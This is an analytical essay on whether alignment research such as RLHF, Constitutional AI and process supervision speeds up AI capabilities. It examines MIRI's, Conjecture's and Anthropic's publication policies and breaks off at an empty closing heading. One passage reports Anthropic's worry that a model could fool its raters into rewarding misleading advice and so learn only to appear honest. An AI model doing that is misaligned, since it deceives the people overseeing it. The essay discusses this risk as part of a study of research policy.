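# Tests for judging in advance whether alignment research will advance AI capabilities

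## What a capability externality is and what a test must decide in advance

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, and alignment research is the part that aims to make them do what people intend. Some of this work also makes the systems better at most other things or easier to sell, which speeds up AI development. Researchers who worry about very capable AI see this as a drawback, because faster progress leaves less time to deal with the dangers. They call this side effect a capability externality, after the economists' term for an effect on people who had no part in the decision.

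Since 2018, researchers and AI companies have proposed ex ante tests, which are rules for spotting capability externalities before anyone knows the consequences of the work. One way to evaluate these tests is to apply them to alignment techniques whose later history is known. Three techniques suit this purpose because many developers later used them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers applied the method to Atari games in 2017 and to language models in 2019, according to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

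Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in December 2022, trains a model on feedback that an AI gives based on written principles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such feedback for aligning a model while preserving its abilities.

Process supervision is feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer only. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented results for process supervision on mathematics problems.

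### General capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to working out how a piece of research bears on risks to humanity's long-term future, gives the most careful definitions. It defines general capabilities as such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its decision-making in typical environments. The word "typical" is necessary because the "no free lunch" theorem implies, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every task that mathematics can define. Without it, nothing could count as a general improvement.

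Elsewhere in the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika give a longer list of general capabilities, which includes prediction, efficiency, planning, "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness. Including the last two is awkward, because much alignment research aims to improve them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's list, a researcher who makes an AI more helpful has advanced a general capability.

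Hendrycks and Mazeika define a capability externality using three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities. Model C has both a better safety score and better general capabilities than A, and the improvement in general capabilities is the externality. Truthfulness is an example of how safety and capabilities can improve together. A model can become more truthful by being right more often, by matching its confidence to its accuracy, or by being more honest. Being right more often is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

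They do not hold that capabilities are bad. A more intelligent model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would have, but it may also do more damage in the wrong hands, so the overall effect of model C on safety is unclear. The word "externality" tends to hide this because it makes people think of pollution. The A-B-C definition also covers only what a model can do. In its wider sense, the term includes any increase in the pace of AI development, which can happen without a change in test scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to the wider sense when they ask researchers to name a way in which their own work "hastens general capabilities".

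### The alignment tax, and when it is negative

For a long time the more common worry was the opposite one, that making a system safer would make it worse. The alignment tax is the loss in performance, or the added cost, of making a system safer. OpenAI's researchers explained why it matters in their paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", they wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and they presented RLHF as a low-tax technique. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) puts the performance part of the tax into a formula:

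$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training, and θ_safe is the model after it. If the score drops from 70 to 67, the tax is 3. If the score rises from 70 to 72, the tax is −2.

Negative taxes do occur. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the small models did markedly worse on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better on tasks without worked examples and about equally well on tasks with them. The paper called these gains "alignment bonuses". Later that year, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited it in their discussion of capability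 externalities, arguing that people prefer smarter models, so training on people's preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent.

So a negative tax and a capability externality can be the same result, but they are not always. OpenAI reported a negative tax for process supervision "at least in the math domain", and that gain may not extend to other domains. The formula also leaves out how much safety the developers gained, which is why *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the tax at a fixed level of safety. A method can also improve a model's performance and still be expensive to develop. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated the tax on performance from the cost of development and the delay before release. His rough guess was that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3.

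A test that clears only methods with a positive tax will tend to favour methods that developers do not use. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out, and a technique has to be adopted to protect anyone. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on inputs altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises training costs, so it has no obvious externality, but most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it for much the same reasons.

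### Differential progress

One answer to this conflict is to accept some gain in capabilities as long as safety gains more. Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom argues that bans are a weak safeguard because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. They should therefore try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear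 before biological weapons. A development that helps attack and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the principle to AI, asking safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. This standard is looser than requiring no externality at all, because a method that makes models much safer and slightly more capable has an externality but still counts as differential progress. They recommend that more cautious researchers also meet the stricter standard.

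People disagree, however, about which technologies belong on which side of the balance. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people would now classify it that way, and wondered how much such judgements depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. Missile defence is another of Nielsen's examples, since it protects a country but may also make that country feel freer to strike first. Nielsen recommends having independent people redo the classification regularly, which is sensible but doesn't much help a researcher who has to decide now.

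### How safety work speeds up AI

Safety work can speed up AI development in at least three ways. The most direct is by improving the model's performance, which an ordinary benchmark will detect. For example, Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code, trained them further with RLHF on ordinary conversation, and found that they programmed better, presumably because they had become better at following instructions.

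A model can also become easier to sell without gaining any knowledge. Leike reports that in OpenAI's human evaluations, people significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Standard benchmarks do not measure this kind of usability well. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that alignment work makes AI attractive to customers and acceptable to governments, and that the resulting success draws in money and talent. Nielsen's main example is the part RLHF played in the launch of ChatGPT and the race that followed. Nobody has a good figure for the size of the effect. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by the RLHF pioneer Paul Christiano, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as some $10 billion of research investment would, mostly thanks to RLHF.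 The commenter was replying to the view that imitation learning, a simpler method, works nearly as well.

The remaining route is the hardest to foresee, because it depends on how other people will build on an idea or tool for their own purposes. Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers found versions of it that improved language models. They also discuss Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for measuring whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, its makers modified a popular software library to generate text faster, which is useful to anyone generating text. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the effect small, since similar tools already existed.

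A test based only on benchmark scores covers the performance route but misses sales and reuse. One of the first things to establish about any test is therefore which routes it covers.

### Which decision, and on what evidence

A researcher choosing a project, a laboratory considering publication and a company about to release a product need different things from a test. Dropping the project prevents it from advancing capabilities but also gives up whatever safety the work would have brought. Keeping the results private mostly prevents others from reusing them, but the laboratory can still improve its own models and sell them. If the laboratory publishes but doesn't deploy, it gives up the sales and still leaves the idea for anyone to use. Publication is also the hardest of these steps to reverse. A company can withdraw a product, but Bostrom observed that once many people share a secret or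 a technology, preventing further spread becomes extremely hard.

Tests also differ in the evidence they require. Some depend only on the purpose or nature of the work, so a researcher can apply them to a one-page proposal. Others need results, including Hendrycks and Mazeika's main recommendation, which is to measure a method's effects on safety and general capabilities. They also provide a questionnaire that requires no measurements, although they demonstrate it on finished papers.

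A test that needs results can guide publication and deployment, but it comes too late to guide the choice of project unless a small trial can provide those results. But small trials can mislead. RLHF reduced capabilities in Bai and colleagues' smaller models and improved them in the larger ones, so a trial on only the smaller models would have missed the externality. Bai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from alignment work on small models.

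### Applying a test to the past

Hindsight is the main danger in trying a test on old cases. Anyone who knows what became of ChatGPT will find it hard to judge a 2021 paper on human feedback only by what was known at the time. The procedure therefore sets a cut-off date before the technique came into wide use and ignores all later evidence. It then applies the test as written, even where a small change of wording would make the test look better. The result is "flagged" if the test indicates a capability externality, "cleared" if it indicates no serious one, and "no verdict" if it does not settle the question on the evidence of the time.

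A cut-off date cannot remove hindsight from the test itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika knew Bai and colleagues' results when they wrote their rules, so flagging RLHF under those rules is weaker evidence of foresight than flagging something they had never come across.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a laboratory trains a chatbot to ask a question whenever a request is ambiguous, to prevent harmful misunderstandings. By the cut-off date of 1 June 2020, the laboratory has a written proposal and the results of one trial on a small model. In that trial, harmful misunderstandings fell from 20 to 12 per hundred requests, and the general capability score fell from 50 to 49. In 2021, a larger model with the same training gains four points on that score and sells very well.

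A rule that flags any method shown to raise the general score gives "cleared", because the 2021 result falls after the cut-off. A rule against all work on helpfulness gives "flagged" based on the proposal alone. A rule that depends on whether rivals would soon have done the same thing gives "no verdict" if nobody outside those companies knew their plans in June 2020. The 2021 figures matter only afterwards, for judging which rule would have served the laboratory best.

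## Withholding results by default: MIRI's 2018 policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. On 22 November 2018 it announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI research.

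MIRI's staff had worried about dangerous results before the 2018 policy. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled how they "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a piece of mathematics, was safe before they released it. In effect, MIRI used to release a result once nobody could find a danger in it, but from November 2018 it withheld results until somebody could name a benefit. The change matters most for results with no known danger or benefit, which include much early theoretical work.

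### Deconfusion

MIRI described its research as "deconfusion", which Nate Soares, then its executive director, defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not explain how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of that equation. A student today can, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts that people can pass on. MIRI believed that "optimization", and "aiming" an AI at a goal, were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700, so nobody could state the alignment problem precisely.

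Logical induction, a typical product of this research, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers don't use it, and MIRI never expected them to. MIRI valued it because nobody could write down such a theory a few years earlier.

The research directions that MIRI began in 2017 involved more software. One aim was to find new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted its algorithms to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but much easier to align. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or convenience, and it said its algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. Still, any AI company would be interested in such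 a method, so the worry about capability externalities was reasonable, at least if the research succeeded.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI used two analogies to explain what success might lead to. One is interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it returns a square root between 1.37 and 1.45, and the user knows that the true answer lies in that range. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives one rounded number without showing how far off it may be. Interval arithmetic makes the result more trustworthy but no faster, so discovering it would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If MIRI's insights were like this, it would want to spread them as widely as possible.

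Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to reason about their algorithms, even though it cannot recognise a cat on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. MIRI thought that if its own insights were like this, it was "much less clear" that publishing them widely would do good, though it did not claim that publication would do harm.

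MIRI said it could not tell in advance which kind its own insights would be, because it is very hard to predict what other ideas a piece of deconfusion may lead to. It took this as a reason to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

The probability analogy supports MIRI's worry better than it supports withholding results. Probability theory is about three centuries older than machine learning, and in the meantime people used it for insurance, astronomy and medicine. A seventeenth-century mathematician who withheld it to see where it led would not have lived to see its use in machine learning, and everyone else would have gone without it. MIRI was thinking of shorter periods, such as five or ten years after an insight, but waiting a few years won't reveal a dangerous use that is much further off.

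### The argument from unpredictability

MIRI gave its reasons as a loose list and said it was not trying to persuade every rational person. The part that concerns capability externalities comes down to three premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict what a conceptual insight will later make possible, and that may include more capable AI.
2. Early results are of little use to other people, so withholding them costs little.
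3. An organisation can always release a result later, but it cannot take one back.

It follows, if all three hold, that results should stay private until there is a good reason to release them.

MIRI attached no numbers to this, but a simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Let *b* be the benefit of publishing a result, *p* the chance that it turns out like probability theory, *c* the harm if it does, and *d* the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose that waiting reveals which kind of result it is, and that the organisation then publishes only the harmless kind. On average, publishing now is worth *b* − *pc*, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*b* − *d*). Waiting is better when

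$$p(c - b) > (1 - p)\,d$$

A result might, for example, have a benefit of 10, a possible harm of 50 and a loss of 2 from waiting. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, publishing now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7.2. If the chance is 1 per cent, publishing now is worth 9.5 and waiting about 7.9. People who cannot tell a 1 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance therefore cannot tell whether to publish or wait. Unpredictability favours secrecy only if the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the loss from waiting, which is roughly what MIRI believed about advanced AI.

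If nobody can predict where an insight will lead, its safety benefits are as hard to foresee as its harms. Yet under MIRI's policy, a possible harm is enough to withhold a result, while publishing it usually requires a specific benefit. The difficulty of prediction does not justify this unequal treatment, though the size of the possible harm might.

MIRI also conceded that the worry matters less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is close. If existing deep learning methods are nearly enough to produce AGI, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities research, and most of MIRI's impact would come from applying its work directly to deep learning systems. In the calculation above, *p* falls, and the loss from waiting probably rises because other safety researchers have less time to use MIRI's findings. The case for the policy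 therefore weakens as AGI gets closer. MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares was sensibly unwilling to commit to a course that was safe only if it was near.

MIRI compared its unpublished work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes. Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put the same knowledge into a few equations. On this view, scientists lost little by waiting for Maxwell instead of reading Faraday's journals, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood them anyway.

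James Clerk Maxwell did have to read Faraday first, though, and a few outsiders were in a similar position with MIRI's work. Some of them commented on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, thought the policy might be beneficial but expected it to be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers teach themselves from MIRI's published work, and suggested posting even rough scraps once MIRI was confident they were safe. John Maxwell suggested that duplication can be useful because independent teams are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. MIRI itself called the loss of collaboration with outsiders "a real cost".

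This premise is also in some tension with the fear of misuse, because a result that is useless to everyone is useless to people building more capable AI. MIRI can answer that somebody might later develop an early result into a useful one, but safety researchers might do that too, in which case the result was worth more to them than it seemed.

By withholding a result, MIRI could still decide later whether to develop it further and whom to tell, including telling only other closed research groups. MIRI acknowledged that releasing a result later gives others less time to build on it and makes them more likely to discover it independently first. Independent discovery wastes effort and removes any protection the secrecy gave. The option to release later is useful only if someone revisits the decision, and MIRI set no date for doing so when it announced the policy.

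### Secrecy as a way to think faster

Some of MIRI's reasons concerned the speed of its research more than the danger of its results. Its researchers reported that they "flinch away" from ideas when they don't yet know whether those ideas could advance capabilities. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process, they said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. The policy let researchers develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its dangers only before sharing it outside MIRI. MIRI also hoped to save time spent writing papers and defending intuitions to strangers. Overall, it expected "a significant net speed-up" in its research.

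The evidence for this came from people who knew what the retreats were meant to achieve. Davidmanheim, another commenter on the LessWrong post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing in public how to prevent certain attacks in case they give somebody ideas. *Secret Innovation*, a mathematical model of research in national security agencies, gives a different reason for secrecy. In the model, secrecy helps risky but potentially valuable projects survive their early phase, because managers in open institutions will not approve the pilot research. MIRI's managers were already enthusiastic about the risky project, so this would not have helped them much.

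If closed research is faster, MIRI has a reason to keep results secret even when none of them are dangerous. Its decision to withhold a result under the policy is therefore only weak evidence that anyone there thought the result was dangerous.

### What the policy cost

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, help outside researchers, get feedback from them and raise money. It also expected keeping secrets to be a social and logistical burden. It intended to work on the hiring problem, was not very worried about outsiders missing its insights, and expected to accept the other drawbacks in full. It said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier, when money was scarcer and outreach was a bigger part of its job.

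Hiring fell short of plan, though it is hard to attribute this to the policy. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser. Its target was ten by the end of 2019, but it now thought six to eight hires were more likely. To find candidates, it ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, which produced one full-time recruit and four interns.

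The fundraiser that opened four days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. Over the whole of 2018, the number of donors fell by 16 per cent and the number of new donors by 27 per cent. However, most of that year came before the policy, and a cryptocurrency boom had inflated the 2017 figures. Two years later, MIRI had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser, and a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, provided more than two-thirds of its reported support for the year. A large funder can ask for a private briefing before giving money, but small donors mostly have to rely on what an organisation publishes, which makes it hard for them to tell whether unpublished research has produced anything.

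The policy most clearly reduced MIRI's ability to show its progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more theoretical work, published predictions of its progress in 2018 and later graded the published results against them. For decision theory, for example, Garrabrant predicted a 3, meaning modest progress, and gave a 2. But more of the research stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the grades were a poor measure of overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it did not know what it would disclose.

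### What the rule leaves open

As a test for judging research in advance, the policy does little more than set a burden of proof. It flags every result until someone makes a case for releasing it, and that would include the results behind each of the three techniques considered later. It does not sort research by how dangerous it is, whereas Anthropic's later rule singles out capabilities work. It also does not specify how large a safety benefit must be or how to weigh it against a suspected externality, so two careful people could follow the policy faithfully and release quite different papers.

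The policy also does not help researchers choose projects. MIRI proposed to withhold the results of research that might advance capabilities, not to drop the research, so a researcher with a one-page proposal cannot use the policy to decide whether to begin.

Keeping results private removes most of the risk that a nonprofit with no AI product will speed up AI, because its results would do so mainly through other people's use of them. Secrecy helps less at a company, which could still use a private method to improve its own models. Unlike a rule about disclosure, answering Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions about measured effects on capabilities would at least reveal that improvement.

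Reactions in 2018 tended to depend on what people thought MIRI was for. Ben Pace, commenting on LessWrong, thought the policy "quite sensible" for an organisation concerned only with research progress, but "a very bad strategy" for outreach or building the field. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy was useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

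### What happened to the research

The data Clark hoped for was hard to interpret. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up on the work partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

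This is some evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed up the research, although the work might have gone even more slowly in public. If the theory was flawed, outside critics might have found the flaw sooner, and MIRI had listed the loss of their feedback among the policy's drawbacks. The failure is even weaker evidence about whether secrecy prevented a capability externality, because a project that doesn't work produces little that could leak. MIRI kept the policy after the project ended. It reported that most of its other research was also private by default, and that what it did publish, such as a new mathematical framework for describing agents, was unrepresentative.

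MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority, though MIRI still supported some technical research. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development. In 2018 they had justified secrecy partly by saying that outreach was not MIRI's job. That reason no longer applied, but the fear of advancing capabilities could still justify keeping particular results private.

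In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski, one of MIRI's longest-serving theorists, still thought that some worthwhile research should be done in secret, even in great secrecy, but felt "somewhat burned-out" about doing it after the experience at MIRI. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a donor was still asking for an account of the undisclosed projects. A MIRI employee confirmed that the organisation had closed its research years before for fear of speeding up AI, but said that it withheld full lists of its work and spending to stay free to try unusual things.

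### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Conjecture, a start-up working on alignment, published a more detailed set of rules in July 2022. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", information that can do harm by spreading, and only those that could advance AGI capabilities. Where MIRI had one default for results, Conjecture assigns a level of disclosure to each project when it starts:

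| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Agreement of everyone on the project and of the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

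The coordinator, at first Conjecture's chief executive, knows about every secret and private project. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify any refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret.

A longer version of Conjecture's policy, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, explains why the company limited secrets even among its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows a weakness in MIRI's simpler distinction between internal and external, because a result that everyone in a growing organisation knows may not stay internal for long.

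Conjecture also gave five examples of presumptive infohazards, all concerned with training neural networks faster. Three are code, techniques, and theories that lead to techniques. The other two involve nothing new. Staff should not let outsiders know that Conjecture is using a published technique to train networks faster, or that it is interested in doing so, because this draws attention to the technique. MIRI's argument was about insights with unknown uses, so it would not have covered these last two examples.

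The examples make Conjecture's policy easier to apply than MIRI's in clear cases, but they help less with the conceptual work that worried MIRI. Almost any insight into how AI systems work could conceivably lead to capabilities progress, so a cautious reader would make nearly everything secret. A less cautious reading requires a further standard, which the policy does not provide. The procedure for opening up a project is more exact, but everyone on a secret project must agree before it moves to the less restricted "private" category. Each person who joins therefore adds another possible veto, even though a secret is harder to keep when more people know it.

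Like MIRI, Conjecture assumed that the work would go ahead. It expected some employees to work on hazardous projects, since alignment research produces ideas for making AI more capable. In one of its examples, an employee on a public project thinks of experiments that might have capability benefits. Conjecture suggests that the employee could start a secret project to find out how dangerous the experiments are.

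## Sorting research by its aim: Anthropic's 2023 categories

Under MIRI's default, a result stayed private until somebody made a case for releasing it. Anthropic, which trains and sells large language models, chose a narrower rule. *Core views on AI safety*, its strategy statement from March 2023, divides the company's research into three categories, and the company generally withholds only one.

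| Category | Purpose of the work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making AI systems better at any sort of task | Writing, image generation and game playing; more efficient language models; better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | New algorithms for training AI systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate, automated red-teaming |
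| Alignment science | Finding out whether AI systems really are aligned, and whether current methods will still work on more capable ones | Interpretability, red-teaming, using language models to evaluate other language models |

Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

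Anthropic said of capabilities research, "We generally don't publish this kind of work", and explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The word "generally" allows exceptions, but Anthropic did not say what would justify one.

### Aim and effect

Anthropic defined capabilities research as work "aimed at" general improvement, so a project's category depends mainly on the researchers' aim. RLHF improved Bai and colleagues' larger models on general tests, an externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition. Anthropic still put RLHF under alignment capabilities because its purpose was to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that such techniques are often "economically valuable" but did not treat this as a reason to withhold them.

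A rule about aims is easy to apply to a proposal, because researchers usually know their aims even when they don't know how others will use the result. The rule also lets safety researchers share most of their work, which MIRI's default did not.

Taken literally, though, the rule can never flag capability externalities, because it restricts only research aimed at capabilities, and these externalities come from research aimed at safety. If two teams ran the same experiment, one to make a chatbot safer and the other to make it sell better, only the second team would have to keep its paper private.

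Anthropic applied this less literally in practice. In the online discussion of the document, a reader suggested that some alignment capabilities research, especially work like RLHF, should also stay private. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish.

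So the categories gave researchers a starting presumption, which Anthropic could override with a private judgement about risks and benefits. That judgement is closer to the principle of differential progress than the published rule is, but outsiders cannot apply it because they don't know how Anthropic estimated them or how large a risk it would accept.

### A reinforcement learning algorithm with a safety purpose

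Suppose a researcher notices that models trained with RLHF learn to flatter people, because the reward model scores flattery as if it were good advice. The researcher invents a reinforcement learning algorithm that detects unreliable scores and gives them less weight. Flattery falls. The algorithm also halves the amount of training needed, because the model spends less time learning from bad scores. It isn't specific to flattery or honesty, so it works just as well when the reward is for winning a game or writing a program that runs.

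This is a new algorithm that aims to make AI systems more honest, so it belongs under alignment capabilities. It also belongs under capabilities, because Anthropic explicitly placed research that "improves reinforcement learning algorithms" there. The algorithm is cleared if judged by its aim but flagged if judged by Anthropic's example. Anthropic did not say which takes priority, so the rule as written gives no verdict.

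The case is difficult because the capabilities category mixes two kinds of criterion. Its general definition concerns the purpose of the work, but better reinforcement learning algorithms and more efficient language models are on the list because of what people can do with them. The two criteria usually agree, but they conflict when somebody builds a general-purpose tool to solve a safety problem.

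One could repair the rule by asking whether the improvement would also help train a model for a different goal. Examples of flattery marked by human raters would not help anyone train a model to win games, but the algorithm would. The laboratory could then publish the examples and the finding about flattery, and keep the algorithm private. Other safety researchers would know about the problem but would have to find their own solution. The repaired rule would also no longer sort research by its aim, since it depends on how other people could reuse the result.

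Even a rule based only on aims would depend on who described them. A researcher who wants to publish could accurately emphasise the reduction in flattery, while a company that wants to keep an advantage over its rivals could just as accurately emphasise the savings in training.

### Was RLHF safety research?

Anthropic found the categories useful partly because AI safety researchers often argued about whether the development of RLHF was "really" safety research, given that it also made money. Anthropic believed it was, arguing that later safety methods had needed RLHF, that RLHF makes models better able to help with alignment research, and that its commercial value may encourage developers to invest in safety.

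**Later safety methods needed RLHF.** Anthropic said that it could not have done its work on debate, automated red-teaming, Constitutional AI and AI-generated evaluations if nobody had developed RLHF first. But it also said that capabilities research produces the models it uses in alignment research, and that Constitutional AI and debate can only work on large models. It still withheld capabilities research. So being necessary for later safety work is not enough to make something safety research, because training a larger model would then qualify too.

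Anthropic could answer that RLHF gave later researchers a way to steer models, whereas capabilities research only supplied the models. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on the purpose of RLHF, which was the point in dispute.

The value of these later methods also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described scenarios ranging from optimistic ones, in which RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. In the pessimistic scenarios, RLHF is the foundation for methods that will fail, and any acceleration it causes brings the danger closer. When a reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, an employee answered that opinions inside the company averaged out to roughly equal weight on each. The employee also said that research was most productive in the relatively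 optimistic scenarios, where it might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20 to 30 per cent. Another reader objected that the scenarios call for conflicting choices, since rapidly scaling up models is fine if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible.

The employee's example includes the benefit but not this harm. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios, and the research raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in one of them. The average gain is about 3.3 points. If the research also speeds up AI enough to lower the chance by 5 points in each of the other two, the average loss is the same amount and cancels the gain. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the pessimistic scenarios get about a third of the weight, the loss is too important to leave out.

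**It makes models better at helping with alignment research.** Anthropic's reason was that alignment capabilities work makes models more honest and more "corrigible" (willing to accept correction). The main difficulty is that a model that can help alignment researchers can usually help capabilities researchers too. Anthropic noted in 2023 that code-writing models were already making AI researchers more productive.

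A defender of RLHF can reply that capabilities researchers would have had AI assistants anyway, so alignment researchers would only have fallen further behind if they had gone without. This is plausible for coding, since models could write some code before RLHF, but less clear for general research assistance, which depends more on following instructions well.

The claim about honesty is also open to some doubt. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warned that an AI system might fool the people who rate it into rewarding misleading advice. RLHF would then teach the model only to appear honest. Anthropic responded by looking for better ways to supervise models, with AI systems helping people give feedback. If RLHF was a necessary step towards those methods, the argument again depends on its first ground.

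**It gives developers a reason to invest in safety.** Anthropic argued that if alignment research makes models more valuable to people, AI developers may put more effort into making their models safer and detecting failures. In *Anthropic*, critical notes from April 2023, Matuschak found the whole document unpersuasive on this kind of question. Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate, or explained why other laboratories would pay attention to the safety work it published.

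Other laboratories did pay attention to RLHF, but a company can respond to RLHF's success by investing in the parts of alignment that please customers and neglecting the rest. Customers are much more likely to notice that a chatbot follows instructions badly than that its developer has no good way to detect deception.

Anthropic's chief executive has since given some reason to doubt that investment in safety is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete on safety. By September 2026, Amodei had become convinced that companies also needed to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks had time to keep up. Developers may have invested more in safety than they would have without RLHF, but in Amodei's view this was not enough to keep pace with capabilities.

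Even if Anthropic was right on all three points, those points show only that RLHF helped safety. Whether to publish it depends on how much it helped compared with how much it accelerated AI. Someone could agree that RLHF was safety research and still think its inventors should have kept it private, but Anthropic's categories leave little room for that view.

### Holding back the first Claude

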